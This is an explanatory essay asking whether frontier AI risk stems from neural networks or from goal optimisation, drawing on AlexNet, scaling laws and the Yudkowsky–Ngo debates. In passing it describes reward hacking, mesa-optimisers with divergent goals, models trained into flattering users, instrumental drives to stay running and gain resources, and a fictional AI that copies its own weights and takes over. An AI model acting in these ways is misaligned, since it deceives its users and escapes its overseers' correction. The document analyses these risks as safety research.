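# Are frontier AI systems dangerous because they are neural networks or because they optimise for goals?

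## The question, the terms and the main positions

Frontier AI systems are the most capable general-purpose AI models available, including the large language models behind ChatGPT and Claude. Nearly all of them are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on many numerical weights set by a training process rather than by a programmer. Developers also increasingly train them to achieve goals, such as fixing a program or finishing a task that takes many steps. Some researchers expect that much more capable systems could do enormous harm, up to human extinction. They disagree about whether the danger comes from the networks, which are hard to inspect and behave in ways their makers did not choose, or from pursuing goals, which a machine of any design might do too well.

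The answer affects what developers should build. An equally capable system written in readable code would be much safer than a neural network if the danger comes from the network itself, but about as dangerous if it comes from pursuing goals. In the second case, developers would need to remove the goal.

A second dispute is about why neural networks work so well. Some people credit the features the networks learn, others the amount of computation behind them, and others a general ability to find whatever works. Those who credit this general ability tend to expect capable networks to pursue goals, while the others have less reason to.

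### Networks and how training shapes them

A colour photograph of 100 by 100 pixels is 30,000 numbers, three for each pixel. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (Hanada, 2026) treats telling cats from dogs as finding a good map from those numbers to 0 for a dog or 1 for a cat, which in principle is no different from drawing a best-fit line through points on a graph. The network is a long formula with adjustable numbers called weights. Each of its units multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple curve, and the outputs of one layer of units are the inputs of the next. With random weights the formula gives nonsense. To train it, engineers choose a cost function, which measures how far its answers are from the right ones on labelled examples, and run a program that changes the weights until the cost is low. They keep some photographs back for testing,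 because a network can score perfectly on its training examples by memorising them.

A crude way to find good weights is to try small random changes and keep those that help. Cold Takes' *Supplement to “Why AI alignment could be hard”* describes improving a noughts-and-crosses strategy this way, by changing a handful of its moves at random until a new version beats the old one, then starting again from the winner. Gradient descent instead calculates, for every weight, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss and by how much, then moves all the weights a small distance in the direction that lowers it.

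*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) applies the same procedure to a single number to compute the square root of two. The error of a guess x is (x² − 2)², which is zero when x² equals 2, and the slope of the error is 4x(x² − 2). At a starting guess of 1 the slope is −4, so the guess should go up. With a step of one thousandth of the slope, it moves to 1.004, and after enough repetitions it settles at 1.41421. Training a large language model adjusts a hundred billion numbers or more at once in this way, and leaves no record of why any of them ended up where it did.

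Pretraining and reinforcement learning differ in what the loss function measures. In pretraining, the network goes through a huge body of text, most of it by human writers, and predicts each word from the words before it. The text always contains the right answer. The loss is high when the network gave the actual next word a low probability, and the network's predictions don't affect the text that follows. In reinforcement learning, the system has no answer to copy. It acts and receives a score, called the reward, perhaps only at the end of a long series of actions. Training then makes the actions that led to a high score more likely, including ones that nobody had in mind. Reward hacking is when a system scores well on the stated measure in a way its designers did not want.

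Both kinds of training are optimisation, since both adjust the network to raise or lower a number. But the finished network may not optimise anything when it runs. Flint classes a network that picks out faces in photographs as an AI system but not an optimising system, although optimisation produced it. A trained network that does carry out optimisation internally is called a mesa-optimiser, and its goal may differ from the goal of its training.

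### Optimisation and search

For the danger question, optimisation means a kind of result: something steers events into a small target. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and perhaps the best-known pessimist about advanced AI, proposed a measure of it early on. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, starts by ranking all possible outcomes in the order in which the process prefers them. Count the outcomes that rank at least as high as the one that came about, and divide by the total. The smaller the fraction, the smaller the target. The logarithm turns it into bits:

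optimisation power = log₂ (all possible outcomes ÷ outcomes at least as good as the one achieved)

If only one outcome in a million would have been as good, the process exerted about 20 bits of optimisation. The formula has no term for the machinery or for effort. A reader objected under the essay that a measure that ignores the number of trials reflects the size of the problem more than the power of whatever solved it. The formula also needs a preference ordering, which an observer usually has to infer. Thirty coin tosses always give some string, and an observer could claim afterwards that a mind wanted exactly that string. To guard against this, Yudkowsky requires that supposing a goal improve one's predictions by enough to outweigh the complexity it adds.

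Flint defines an optimising system without referring to preferences, as one that tends to move from a wide range of starting points to a small set of end states, and continues to do so when disturbed. The square-root program qualifies because it still arrives at 1.41421 if its current guess is overwritten with 3 while it is running, although a negative number would send it to the other root. A ball rolling into a valley also qualifies, as does a team of builders who rebuild a wall after someone knocks it down. These systems differ in strength. A fence halfway down the slope stops the ball, but not if there is also a robot in the valley whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom. The robot is also easy to redirect, since a tiny change to its memory would make it take the ball somewhere else, while no tiny change would do that to a ball moving under gravity.

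Search, by contrast, is a mechanism in which a program generates candidate actions or plans, scores them and keeps the best, as a chess program does when it looks ahead. Search is one way to optimise, but the ball does so without it. A network might too, if long training has given it a good response to every situation and it acts without comparing alternatives. Conversely, a program can search through millions of positions and affect nothing beyond a chessboard, or search extensively with a bad scoring rule and achieve nothing useful.

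This makes it risky to infer what is inside a system from its behaviour. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) uses the example of animals or programs that head for cheese. They may all behave alike but work in radically different ways. A mouse may reach the cheese every time while tracking only something yellow. Looking inside such a mouse would not reveal cheese as its goal, because its environment is part of what makes it a cheese-seeker.

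There may still be limits to how much agents' internals can differ. *General agents contain world models* (2025) defines an agent only by its competence. For any goal up to a given depth n, the agent's chance of success must be within a set margin δ of the best possible. The paper argues that any such agent must contain a model of how its environment works. This result assumes that the agent can observe the whole environment, which real-world systems seldom can, and it doesn't show that the agent uses its model to search through plans.

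### Where the danger might lie

Yudkowsky attributes the danger to a system's ability to steer towards outcomes. In written conversations that MIRI published from late 2021, a reader tried to distinguish systems that reliably bring about outcomes from systems that choose their actions by forecasting consequences. Yudkowsky asked the reader to forget the distinction for now and to "understand the work before understanding the engines". On this view, a plan powerful enough to remake the world is dangerous whatever produced it. Having the system only write the plan and leaving people to carry it out hardly helps, because people could not check a plan that powerful.

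One reason to expect trouble from strong steering is instrumental convergence, the claim that many different final goals favour the same intermediate aims, such as staying in operation or gaining resources. For example, any successful chess program protects its queen, whether or not a programmer told it to, because having a queen helps it win. Alexander Turner and colleagues have proved a version of the claim for idealised agents.

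The argument must also explain why the system's goal would be a bad one, and this is where neural networks come in. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that AI systems are "grown, not crafted". Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of the book, retells their comparison with parents, who know how to make a baby but have hardly any idea how its DNA will turn into behaviour. Yudkowsky and Soares do not deny that engineers know a great deal. *Why does gradient descent matter?*, a page of the book's online supplement, grants that the code which adjusts the weights is ordinary and readable, but describes what it produces as "a mostly-working answer stumbled over by a simple optimizer".

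Yudkowsky and Soares use flattery as their example in *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, another page of the supplement. Training often rewarded language models for flattering the user. If engineers could craft a model's goals, they might try to make it aim to help the person, with praise where praise helps. Training seems instead to have produced something more like a bare impulse to flatter, which does real damage when the user is at risk of psychosis. They add that even a training method that produced only coherent, long-term goals would leave a problem, because more than one goal fits the training data.

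In this argument, nobody can choose the system's goal because neural networks are grown through training, and a wrong goal would be deadly rather than a nuisance because the system optimises for it. The point about optimisation would still apply if neural networks were replaced, provided that nobody knew how to write down the right goal by hand either.

The part about growing has drawn the more practical objections. The book compares training with natural selection, which favoured reproduction and left people with a craving for ice cream. Kraus points out that evolution had no engineer who could stop it, run clever tests and make changes. *Intentional design*, a February 2026 essay by the company Goodfire, goes further. It proposes using interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a network) to shape what the network learns from each training example. Goodfire is developing this technology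 itself, and the essay sets out a vision more than a result. Engineers could learn the rules of training by ordinary experiment, without reading a single weight, if similar networks and similar data reliably lead to similar goals, but not if small accidents in training lead to very different ones.

*Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) also attributes the danger to optimisation, but gives architecture a large role. It argues that a system built on optimisation cannot respond to norms. An executive who chases earnings can still hold back on moral grounds, even if he fails to, because natural selection shaped his brain but does not govern each thing it does. But something similar may be true of a neural network, since gradient descent shaped its weights and the finished network may not be optimising anything.

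The AI company Conjecture attributes the danger to the neural network itself. Its *A roadmap for cognitive software and a humanist future of AI* describes a codebase at Oracle, the database company, so complex that nobody understands it well enough to find its security flaws. Conjecture considers current AI worse because it has no codebase at all, only "a huge blob of numbers". A network can be dangerous in this way without having a goal, if people rely on it for something important and cannot tell when it will fail. This is a strong argument about unreliable software, but it is less clear that it establishes a risk of human extinction, because undirected faults tend to be scattered and people can often repair them one at a time.

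Another view is that neither networks nor goals are very dangerous unless people deploy AI carelessly. Kraus does not go that far, and he thinks even a small chance of extinction is too high, but his review contains much of the argument for this view. In the book's story, a fictional AI called Sable takes over the world after its developer does no real safety testing and hundreds of companies adopt it without question, with no meaningful regulation. Tighter security might have kept Sable from copying its own weights or starting a pandemic. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that you can learn little about an AI strong enough to kill everyone from one weak enough to test safely, because a failed test of the strong one would itself be the catastrophe. Kraus sees no reason to assume a sharp divide between the two. If capability rises gradually, each generation of systems can help make the next one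 safe.

### Ngo's objection

In 2021 Yudkowsky used the word "consequentialism" to mean steering by consequences, not the ethical theory of that name. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, spent several long sessions on a chat server that autumn trying to clarify the concept. He agreed that a large amount of consequentialism would be very dangerous, but doubted whether the concept was precise enough for anyone to draw conclusions about the systems that would come before that point.

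The idea of optimising for goals draws on expected utility theory, in which a coherent agent weights the value of each possible outcome by its probability and picks the action with the highest total. An agent that breaks the theory's rules can end up accepting a series of trades that leaves it poorer. Ngo accepted this for small artificial problems, but suspected that elsewhere the theory became a metaphor, as when people call cultural change a kind of evolution. He therefore asked for predictions made in advance, which he thought would show whether a concept has definite content or whether its user is fitting it to events afterwards.

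Yudkowsky replied that successful prediction was the wrong test. Newton's theory of gravity earned trust by predicting Neptune, but people accept probability theory without a comparable prediction. He thought the proper question about such an abstraction was how we know that something real approximates it. Ngo answered that he first had to know whether the abstraction made sense at all. It is clear how to apply calculus to the planets, he said, but it was not clear to him how to apply consequentialism to neural networks.

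Ngo and Yudkowsky also interpreted GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, differently. Ngo took it as a sign that a system could reason fairly well without being much of an agent. He thought it might therefore be possible to build AIs that understand the world far better than people do but are less inclined to act on that understanding. Yudkowsky saw GPT-3 as a collection of memorised shallow patterns and weak evidence about deeper problem-solving. He argued that a system that learns to drive red cars can also drive blue ones, and he thought that proving hard theorems and manipulating people had more in common than Ngo supposed. He came close to predicting that adding more layers to GPT-3 would not, on its own, produce general intelligence. Developers later added reinforcement learning to their language models, so this conjecture was never cleanly tested.

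Ngo's complaint about definitions still applies. The research group Dovetail believes that the danger of powerful AI comes from its ability to optimise its surroundings, yet Dovetail's *Defining optimization* lists an exact definition among the group's unsolved core problems. Dovetail also grants that some optimisation is harmless. Bits and basins of attraction can describe a system that steers, but which kinds of training will turn a network into such a system, and how strong it must be before its intermediate aims become a threat, are empirical questions that these concepts cannot settle.

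### What makes networks powerful

Representation learning is the process by which a network develops internal features for describing its inputs during training. A network trained on photographs might represent edges and textures in its early layers and ears or muzzles in its later ones. Engineers used to write such features by hand. If networks are powerful because they learn features, a network should outperform a system with hand-written features even when both have the same data and computing power, and features learned on one task should help with others.

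Scale means the amount of computation, data and weights that go into a model. If scale matters most, enlarging the same design should keep improving it at a steady rate, and clever changes to the design should matter little. Yudkowsky has conceded that he missed this possibility. In his 2008 debates, he expected AI to advance quickly by improving itself, and he gave little thought to progress from running a simple method on ten thousand chips. GPT-3 had a simpler design and more general abilities than even he had argued such systems would have.

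The third explanation attributes the power of these systems to optimisation in general, which neural networks are only one way of doing. If so, adding search or reinforcement learning should bring large gains without a larger network, and optimisers that contain no network should show the same inventiveness and the same unwelcome surprises. Some evidence counts against a strong form of this explanation. *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* lists alarming-sounding methods that researchers have already tried, including networks that edit their own weights and networks that learn to optimise other networks. If better optimisation were all that mattered, one might have expected methods like these to become standard, but the standard method is still plain gradient descent on a fixed design.

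More than one of these explanations can be true. Gradient descent is itself an optimiser, and it produces features, among other things. Scale gives it more data to learn features from and more weights to store them in. A game-playing program can use a network to judge positions and a search to pick the move. Researchers can separate these contributions by finding cases where one factor changes and the others stay roughly the same.

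The same kind of comparison helps with the danger question. If the harm comes from networks, networks with no goal should go badly wrong, and if it comes from goals, goal-driven programs with no network should go badly wrong too. Predicting text counts as "no goal" in the table because the model is trained only to match existing data, though it may still pick up goal-like behaviour from the people whose writing it imitates.

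| Case | What it is | Neural network? | Trained or built to pursue a goal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Image classifier | Yes | No |
| GPT-3 | Language model that predicts text | Yes | No |
| AlphaZero | Board-game program with a network and a search | Yes | Yes |
| Stockfish | Chess program built around search | Not originally | Yes |
| Evolved programs | Code that improves by mutation and selection | No | Yes |
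| CoinRun agent | Video-game player | Yes | Yes |
| Sokoban agent | Puzzle player | Yes | Yes |
| Emergent misalignment | Language models that imitate harmful examples | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Language model with reinforcement learning added | Yes | Yes |
| Hugging Face break-in | Attack by language-model agents | Yes | Yes |
| Three proposed designs | Plans for safer systems, including Yoshua Bengio's and Yann LeCun's | Varies | Varies |

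## AlexNet, 2012: learned features or more computing power

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs. From 2010 it was used in a yearly contest in which programs had to name what a photograph showed. In 2012 the entrants had about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 categories. A program could make five guesses for each test photograph, and its top-5 error rate was the share of photographs for which all five were wrong. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto won with a neural network now called AlexNet. Its top-5 error rate was 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. AlexNet only labels photographs and pursues no goal, so it is mainly relevant to the question of where the power of neural networks comes from.

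A like-for-like comparison narrows the gap slightly. According to the official ImageNet results (2012), the Toronto team's 15.3% entry used extra training photographs, and its entry using only the supplied ones had an error of 16.4%. Both entries averaged several networks, and the runner-up also combined several classifiers. A single network had an error of 18.2% (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*). That network had about 60 million weights in eight layers and took five to six days to train on two GTX 580s, graphics cards sold for playing video games.

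The leading rivals relied on features that researchers had designed by hand. The University of Oxford's entry, for example, described small patches of each photograph using SIFT, a standard method for recording the edges in a patch, and some colour statistics. It condensed each type of description into about 135,000 numbers per photograph, and a simple classifier for each category then took a weighted sum of all 270,000 or so. Training set the weights in that sum, but people had chosen what to measure in the photographs.

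AlexNet started from raw pixels, but its first layer learned filters similar to those engineers had been writing by hand, which respond to edges at particular angles and to blobs of colour. The later layers differed more from hand-written features. The last layer before the output represents a photograph as 4,096 numbers, and these were similar for elephants in quite different poses, even where the pixels had little in common.

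All this favours learned features, but there is also a good case for computing power. Researchers had been training networks to learn their own features since the 1980s, with disappointing results. In a preface to a later reprint, Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote that those networks had lacked labelled data and computation. They also expected their own results to improve "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets to become available".

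Hand-designed features also improved with scale in the contest, although the results don't list how much computation the leading rivals used. A team from Xerox and the French institute INRIA had an error of 33.4% when it described each photograph with 64,000 numbers, and 27.1% with about a million, although it also changed how it combined them. The best eight entries with hand-designed features came from three teams and had errors between 26.2% and 27.3%. These close results suggest a limit, though it may apply only to the similar methods the teams used.

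The Toronto team also tested a version of AlexNet with half as many filters in most of the filter layers. Its top-5 error was 1.2 percentage points higher, a small difference compared with AlexNet's lead over its rivals. Removing one of the middle layers lowered first-guess accuracy by about 2 points, although each of these layers held less than 1% of the weights, so the number of weights can't be all that matters. But each of these layers applies the same few weights across the whole image, so removing one saves more computation than its share of the weights suggests.

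### Freezing the features

The ability to represent almost anything is not enough to explain why neural networks are powerful, though it is a common explanation. Around 1990, mathematicians proved universal approximation theorems, which show that a network with one hidden layer and enough units can match any continuous function over a limited range as closely as one likes. Polynomials can do the same, but they have not won image recognition contests. In their basic form, the theorems do not establish how many units a task needs, whether gradient descent will find the right weights, or whether the resulting function will be right about new photographs.

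A more useful test is to stop a network from changing its features and see how much worse it gets. The theory of very wide networks provides a way to do this. For a network with weights w and an input photograph x, let f(w, x) be the output and w₀ the random weights at the start of training. As long as the weights stay close to w₀,

f(w, x) ≈ f(w₀, x) + (w − w₀) · ∇f(w₀, x)

The last term, ∇f(w₀, x), is a list with one number per weight. Each number measures how much the output for this photograph would change if that weight changed slightly. The list depends only on the starting weights and the photograph, so training doesn't change it and only adjusts how much each entry counts, as in fitting a straight line to data.

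In a very wide network, each weight needs to move only a tiny distance for the output to fit the training data, so the approximation stays accurate. Researchers call this the lazy regime. The network then behaves like a method that compares a new photograph with every training photograph, using a fixed measure of similarity, the neural tangent kernel. In the feature-learning regime, the weights move far enough to change the network's internal description of a photograph. If real networks were mostly in the lazy regime, developers could perhaps get most of the networks' power from a fixed formula, without internal features that nobody chose.

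Samarin, Roth and Belius (2020), in *On the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel of Standard Finite-Width Convolutional Neural Network Architectures*, ran this test on AlexNet itself. They took ten kinds of snake from ImageNet, with 1,300 training photographs of each, and trained an ordinary AlexNet and a version with its features frozen at their random starting values. The ordinary network classified 53.8% of the test photographs correctly and the frozen one 35.2%. Guessing would give 10%.

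The frozen version had as many adjustable weights as the ordinary network, and it needed more computation per photograph because it required a separate backward pass for each of the ten categories. So neither size nor computing power explains why it did worse. Making AlexNet four times wider, which means roughly sixteen times as many weights, added only 3.2 points to the ordinary network and 4.0 to the frozen one. A larger network might have gained more from a larger set of photographs.

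These were single runs with 500 test photographs, but a gap of nearly 19 points is too large to be sampling noise. A bigger problem is that the frozen version classified only 54.7% of its own training photographs correctly. Samarin and colleagues suspect that many of its millions of fixed features were near duplicates, which makes it hard for gradient descent to fit the data. Part of the gap may therefore come from poor fitting. The gap also varies a lot across the earlier comparisons they collected on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten categories.

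| Network | Pictures | Accuracy, features learned | Accuracy, features fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Ten kinds of snake | 53.8% | 35.2% |
| AlexNet, 4 times wider | Ten kinds of snake | 57.0% | 39.2% |
| LeNet, a small early network | CIFAR-10 | 62.5% | 42.3% |
| LeNet, 60 times wider | CIFAR-10 | 78.8% | 65.6% |
| ResNet-18, a later design, widened | CIFAR-10 | 91.0% | 56.7% |
| A 21-layer network (fixed version infinitely wide) | CIFAR-10 | 83.3% | 77.1% |

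The last row comes from *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net* (Arora and colleagues, 2019), which gives an exact method for calculating the kernel of an infinitely wide image network. A gap of only 6 points suggests that fixed features can work well if the formula behind them is good. In *Enhanced Convolutional Neural Tangent Kernels*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2019) then reached 89% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a fixed kernel, a result they describe as matching AlexNet. Their kernel corresponds to an infinitely wide network in which training adjusts only the last layer.

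This is the best evidence against the view that learned features are essential, but much of the improvement came from knowledge that people supplied, for example that a picture shows the same thing after a small shift or a mirror reflection. The computation required also grows quickly with the number of training pictures, because the method compares each one with every other. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training pictures, and the 1.2 million in the ImageNet contest would require nearly 600 times as many comparisons. A network that learns features can use much more data for the same amount of computation, so it is hard to treat learned features and computing power as rival explanations.

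### A task that requires learned features

Image tests leave some doubt about whether features have to be learned, because someone might still find a better fixed formula. For some artificial problems, researchers can prove that fixed features are not enough. Suppose that each example is a list of 50 numbers, each randomly +1 or −1. The label is the product of the numbers in four of the positions, so it is +1 if an even number of them are −1, and −1 otherwise. The learner sees labelled examples and has to work out which positions matter. This is called a sparse parity problem.

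There are 230,300 ways to choose four positions out of 50, and each gives a different rule. Any two of these rules agree on exactly half of all possible inputs, so they are uncorrelated. A guess with three of the four positions right therefore does no better than one with none right.

This makes the task very hard for a method with fixed features. Daniely and Malach (2020), in *Learning Parities with Neural Networks*, rely on a simple limit. For any fixed feature with values between −1 and 1, the squares of its correlations with all the candidate rules add up to at most 1, because the rules are uncorrelated. For a thousand fixed features, the total is at most 1,000, which averages to about 0.004 for each of the 230,300 rules. For most of the rules, a weighted sum of those features would hardly beat guessing unless the weights were enormous. To be able to learn any of the rules, the method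 needs close to one feature per rule.

A network only has to find the right four inputs. Their sum is 4, 0 or −4 when the correct label is +1, and 2 or −2 when it is −1. Four hidden units are enough to compute the label from the sum.

Finding the four inputs is the hard part. In principle, around 18 examples could contain enough information, since 18 yes-or-no answers can distinguish 262,144 possibilities. But gradient descent needs some indication of which weights to increase, and here no single input, pair or triple is correlated with the label. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) note in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* that when some labels are wrong, gradient descent on any network needs a number of computational steps that grows roughly as nᵏ, for n inputs of which k matter. With 50 inputs of which four matter, nᵏ is 6.25 million, although the theory allows the actual number of steps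 to differ from this by a large constant factor.

Networks do solve small versions. Barak and colleagues tried many designs on problems with up to 30 inputs, of which up to four mattered. With a suitable step size, at least a fifth of the runs of each main design succeeded within 100,000 steps. Accuracy usually stayed near 50% for most of a run and then rose suddenly. Two findings suggest that the networks were not finding the answer by random search. A random search sometimes succeeds at the start, but none of a million training runs did. The length of a run also depended mostly on the network's starting weights and much less on which examples it happened to see.

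Their explanation is that the gradient is slightly different for the relevant inputs from the beginning, and that this difference accumulates over many steps without affecting the error rate until late in training. The network solves this problem by learning a feature, but learning it takes a lot of computation. A programmer who knew that the rule was a parity and that every label was correct could instead find the answer quickly by solving a set of equations.

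Partial clues make the problem much easier for a network. In the version that Daniely and Malach studied, an odd number of inputs matter, say five. Half of the examples are random as before, and in the other half the five relevant inputs are all equal. The product of five equal numbers, each +1 or −1, is that same number, so in those examples each relevant input matches the label. Over all the examples, a relevant input matches the label 75% of the time and an irrelevant one 50%. (With four relevant inputs the product of equal numbers is always +1, and this clue disappears.)

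Now the first step of gradient descent already points to the right inputs. They proved that a network of moderate size can learn the rule, while a method with fixed features still needs the number of features or the size of the weights to grow exponentially with the number of relevant inputs. *Provable Guarantees for Neural Networks via Gradient Feature Learning* (2023) extends this kind of result to problems that combine several parities. Photographs are probably more like the version with clues, since a patch of fur is some evidence of a cat even before the program has found the ears.

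### Random labels and simple solutions

Even a network that can learn good features may memorise its training examples instead, as Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed in 2017. They replaced the labels of CIFAR-10 pictures with random ones and trained standard image networks on them. The networks fitted the random labels almost perfectly but did no better than chance on new pictures. With correct labels, the same kind of training produced networks that did well on new pictures. Those networks could have memorised their labels too, so something led the training to a solution that also worked beyond the training examples.

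One hypothesis is that training favours simple solutions. Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, illustrate it without a neural network. They fit a curve to a few noisy points using more polynomial terms than points, so infinitely many curves fit exactly. Gradient descent starting from zero finds the one with the smallest coefficients. With the standard scaling of the polynomials they use, a high-degree term needs a larger coefficient to have the same effect as a low-degree one. The smooth low-degree terms therefore account for most of the fitted curve, while the high-degree terms fit the noise. Rescaling the polynomials changes this preference, so it depends on both the model and the training method.

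Andrew Gordon Wilson argued in 2025 that much of what seems mysterious about deep learning is not unique to neural networks. Other flexible models can also fit noise and still predict well, and older statistical theory can explain why. He does count feature learning among the things that set neural networks apart.

Chris Mingard and colleagues (2025) studied networks that learn rules about short strings of bits, and found that networks with random weights compute simple rules far more often than complicated ones. When they weakened this tendency by changing the scale of the starting weights, the trained networks did worse on new examples if the true rule was simple. In the theory that Rubin, Davidovich and Ringel (2025) present in *Mitigating the Curse of Detail*, a network needs more training examples when a random network is less likely to come close to the right function by chance.

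If this is right, the design of a network and its starting weights contribute something that neither scale nor feature learning fully explains. But "simple" is hard to define. A parity of four inputs takes one sentence to describe, yet a random network is almost never close to one, and gradient descent struggles to find it. Networks learn to recognise cats quite easily, though nobody has a one-sentence definition of a cat. Without a definition of simplicity that fits such cases, we can predict little about which solution a network will reach from its preference for simple ones. This matters more when the network learns a goal, as in the CoinRun case.

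### More feature learning is not always better

If networks get their power from learned features, one might expect a network to do better the more its features change. Yeom, Ha and Lee tested this on standard image networks in *Over-Alignment vs Over-Fitting* (2026). They multiplied a network's output by a constant and adjusted the step size to match. A smaller constant forces the weights to move further, which changes the features more. They trained every network until it was right on more than 99% of its training pictures.

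Accuracy was highest at an intermediate strength of feature learning. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, one network's accuracy rose from 53.57% to 59.76% when its features changed more than they do by default, then fell when they changed even more. Yeom and colleagues explain the fall with a mathematical model of a small two-layer network, in which very strong feature learning makes the units line up too closely with the training examples early on. The experiments used deep networks, and it is unclear how well this explanation carries over to them.

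Göring, London and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks*, criticise how researchers measure feature learning. The usual measures record how far a network's internal features move during training. To test whether this movement indicates useful learning, they trained networks on correct labels and on shuffled ones. On CIFAR-10, the two main kinds of measure did not distinguish between them, so a network can rebuild its features just as thoroughly when the labels follow no real pattern. On one artificial task, a measure did at first separate the correct labels from the shuffled ones, but rescaling the network's output removed the difference while hardly changing the network's error on new examples.

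They accept that learned features can be very useful, and propose measuring the features' value as the error of the fixed-feature version minus the error of the trained network. On artificial functions that depend on a few inputs, the trained network's error was lower by orders of magnitude once it had about 1,000 examples. On CIFAR-10, the fixed-feature version did about as well as the trained network until there were roughly 10,000 training pictures. If the same is true of photographs in general, AlexNet's learned features may have given it such a large lead partly because it had 1.2 million pictures to learn from and enough computing power to go through them about 90 times.

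## GPT-3 and its successors: what scale explains

GPT-3 is a better test of scale than AlexNet, because OpenAI enlarged an existing system without changing its design much. GPT-3, announced in May 2020, has 175 billion weights, while its predecessor, GPT-2, has 1.5 billion. OpenAI trained it only to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in text mostly from the web. GPT-3's abilities therefore give some idea of how capable a network can become without being trained to pursue goals.

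### Learning from a few examples

Before GPT-3, developers who wanted a language model to do a particular task usually trained it further on thousands of examples. With GPT-3, a user could instead write a few examples in the prompt, such as English words followed by their French translations, and the model would apply the pattern to a new word without any change to its weights. OpenAI called this few-shot learning.

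OpenAI trained eight versions of GPT-3 on the same amount of text, the smallest with 125 million weights. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), Tom Brown and colleagues found that examples in the prompt helped the larger versions more. After a few worked sums, the largest version got every two-digit addition in the test right and 80% of the three-digit ones. The next largest, with 13 billion weights, got about half of the two-digit sums right and fewer than a tenth of the three-digit ones. To check for memorisation, the researchers searched the training text for 2,000 of the three-digit additions and found only 17. Wrong answers often came from failing to carry a one, which suggests that the network was doing some kind of calculation.

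The pseudonymous writer Gwern, in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, took these results as support for the view that intelligence is little more than simple units and learning rules applied to varied experience at a large enough scale. He explains the arithmetic by arguing that a network can memorise a few thousand sums more easily than it can learn to add, but that a large part of the web contains too many sums to memorise. With enough text and enough weights, a procedure for adding becomes the easiest way to predict the answers. Similarly, picking up a pattern from the prompt becomes easier than learning every task separately.

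Gwern had expected the returns to scale to fall off once models reached about 100 billion weights, and he wrote that GPT-3's scores on the standard language benchmarks would not have led him to expect its best writing. The results were also uneven. GPT-3 did no better than guessing at deciding whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences.

Many people had expected a model this large to bring diminishing or even negative returns. One reason, from classical statistics, is that a model with too many adjustable numbers fits the noise in its data. In the curve-fitting example of Lavie and colleagues, the error on new points rose as the number of terms approached the number of points, then fell again as they added more terms. Researchers call this pattern double descent. Beyond the peak in error, the exact number of terms hardly mattered, which helps a company that can afford to train its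 largest model only once.

### The Chinchilla law

In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text, and fitted a formula to their losses:

L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

L is the average loss per token, N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and text, since nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term is the loss added by having too few weights, and the third is the loss added by having too little text. The fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

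DeepMind then trained a model called Chinchilla, with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives

L = 1.69 + 406.4/(7 × 10¹⁰)^0.34 + 410.7/(1.4 × 10¹²)^0.28 ≈ 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16 ≈ 1.94

The loss on one token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to it. An average loss of 1.94 therefore corresponds to a typical probability of about 14% for the actual next token.

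GPT-3 had more weights than Chinchilla but was trained on only 300 billion tokens. If it followed the same formula, its loss would be 1.69 + 0.06 + 0.25, or about 2.00. Most of the avoidable loss, the 0.25, came from too little text, so even an unlimited number of weights would have reduced the total only to 1.94, the same as Chinchilla's. DeepMind had made the same mistake with an earlier model, Gopher, which had 280 billion weights and was also trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla took about as much computation to train as Gopher but scored 67.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, against Gopher's 60.0%. "Scale" therefore covers both weights and text, and the balance between them matters.

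In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reconstructed many of the original data points from a chart and fitted the formula again. They got E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, a = 0.35 and b = 0.37. With their unrounded constants, the estimated loss for Chinchilla is 1.97, which is hardly different from the original estimate. But the part of the loss that more weights and text could remove falls from about 0.25 to 0.16. Researchers can therefore predict the next model's loss fairly well without knowing how much further loss can fall.

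Training computation is roughly proportional to N × D. If developers always choose the best balance of N and D, the original constants imply that halving the avoidable loss takes about 90 times as much computation, and the revised constants imply about 50 times. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* cites a similar finding by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas that AI progress has accelerated, but each unit of it has required more research spending than the last.

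### Why a law for loss does not explain ability

Loss is an average over billions of predictions, so a fall from 2.00 to 1.94 could come from slightly better spelling everywhere or from a new ability to do long division. The relation between loss and an ability also depends on how the ability is scored. Suppose a model must produce a five-digit answer and gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others. If only fully correct answers count, its score rises from 3% to 59% as p rises from 0.5 to 0.9. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that many apparently sudden gains in ability come from such all-or-nothing scoring.

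Very different mechanisms can also produce the same curve. Eric Michaud and colleagues (2023) derived a power law by supposing that a network learns separate skills one after another, starting with those needed most often in the text. Alexander Maloney and colleagues (2022) derived one from a model with fixed random features. A smooth scaling curve therefore cannot show that learned features caused the improvement, although the AlexNet experiments give separate evidence that they help.

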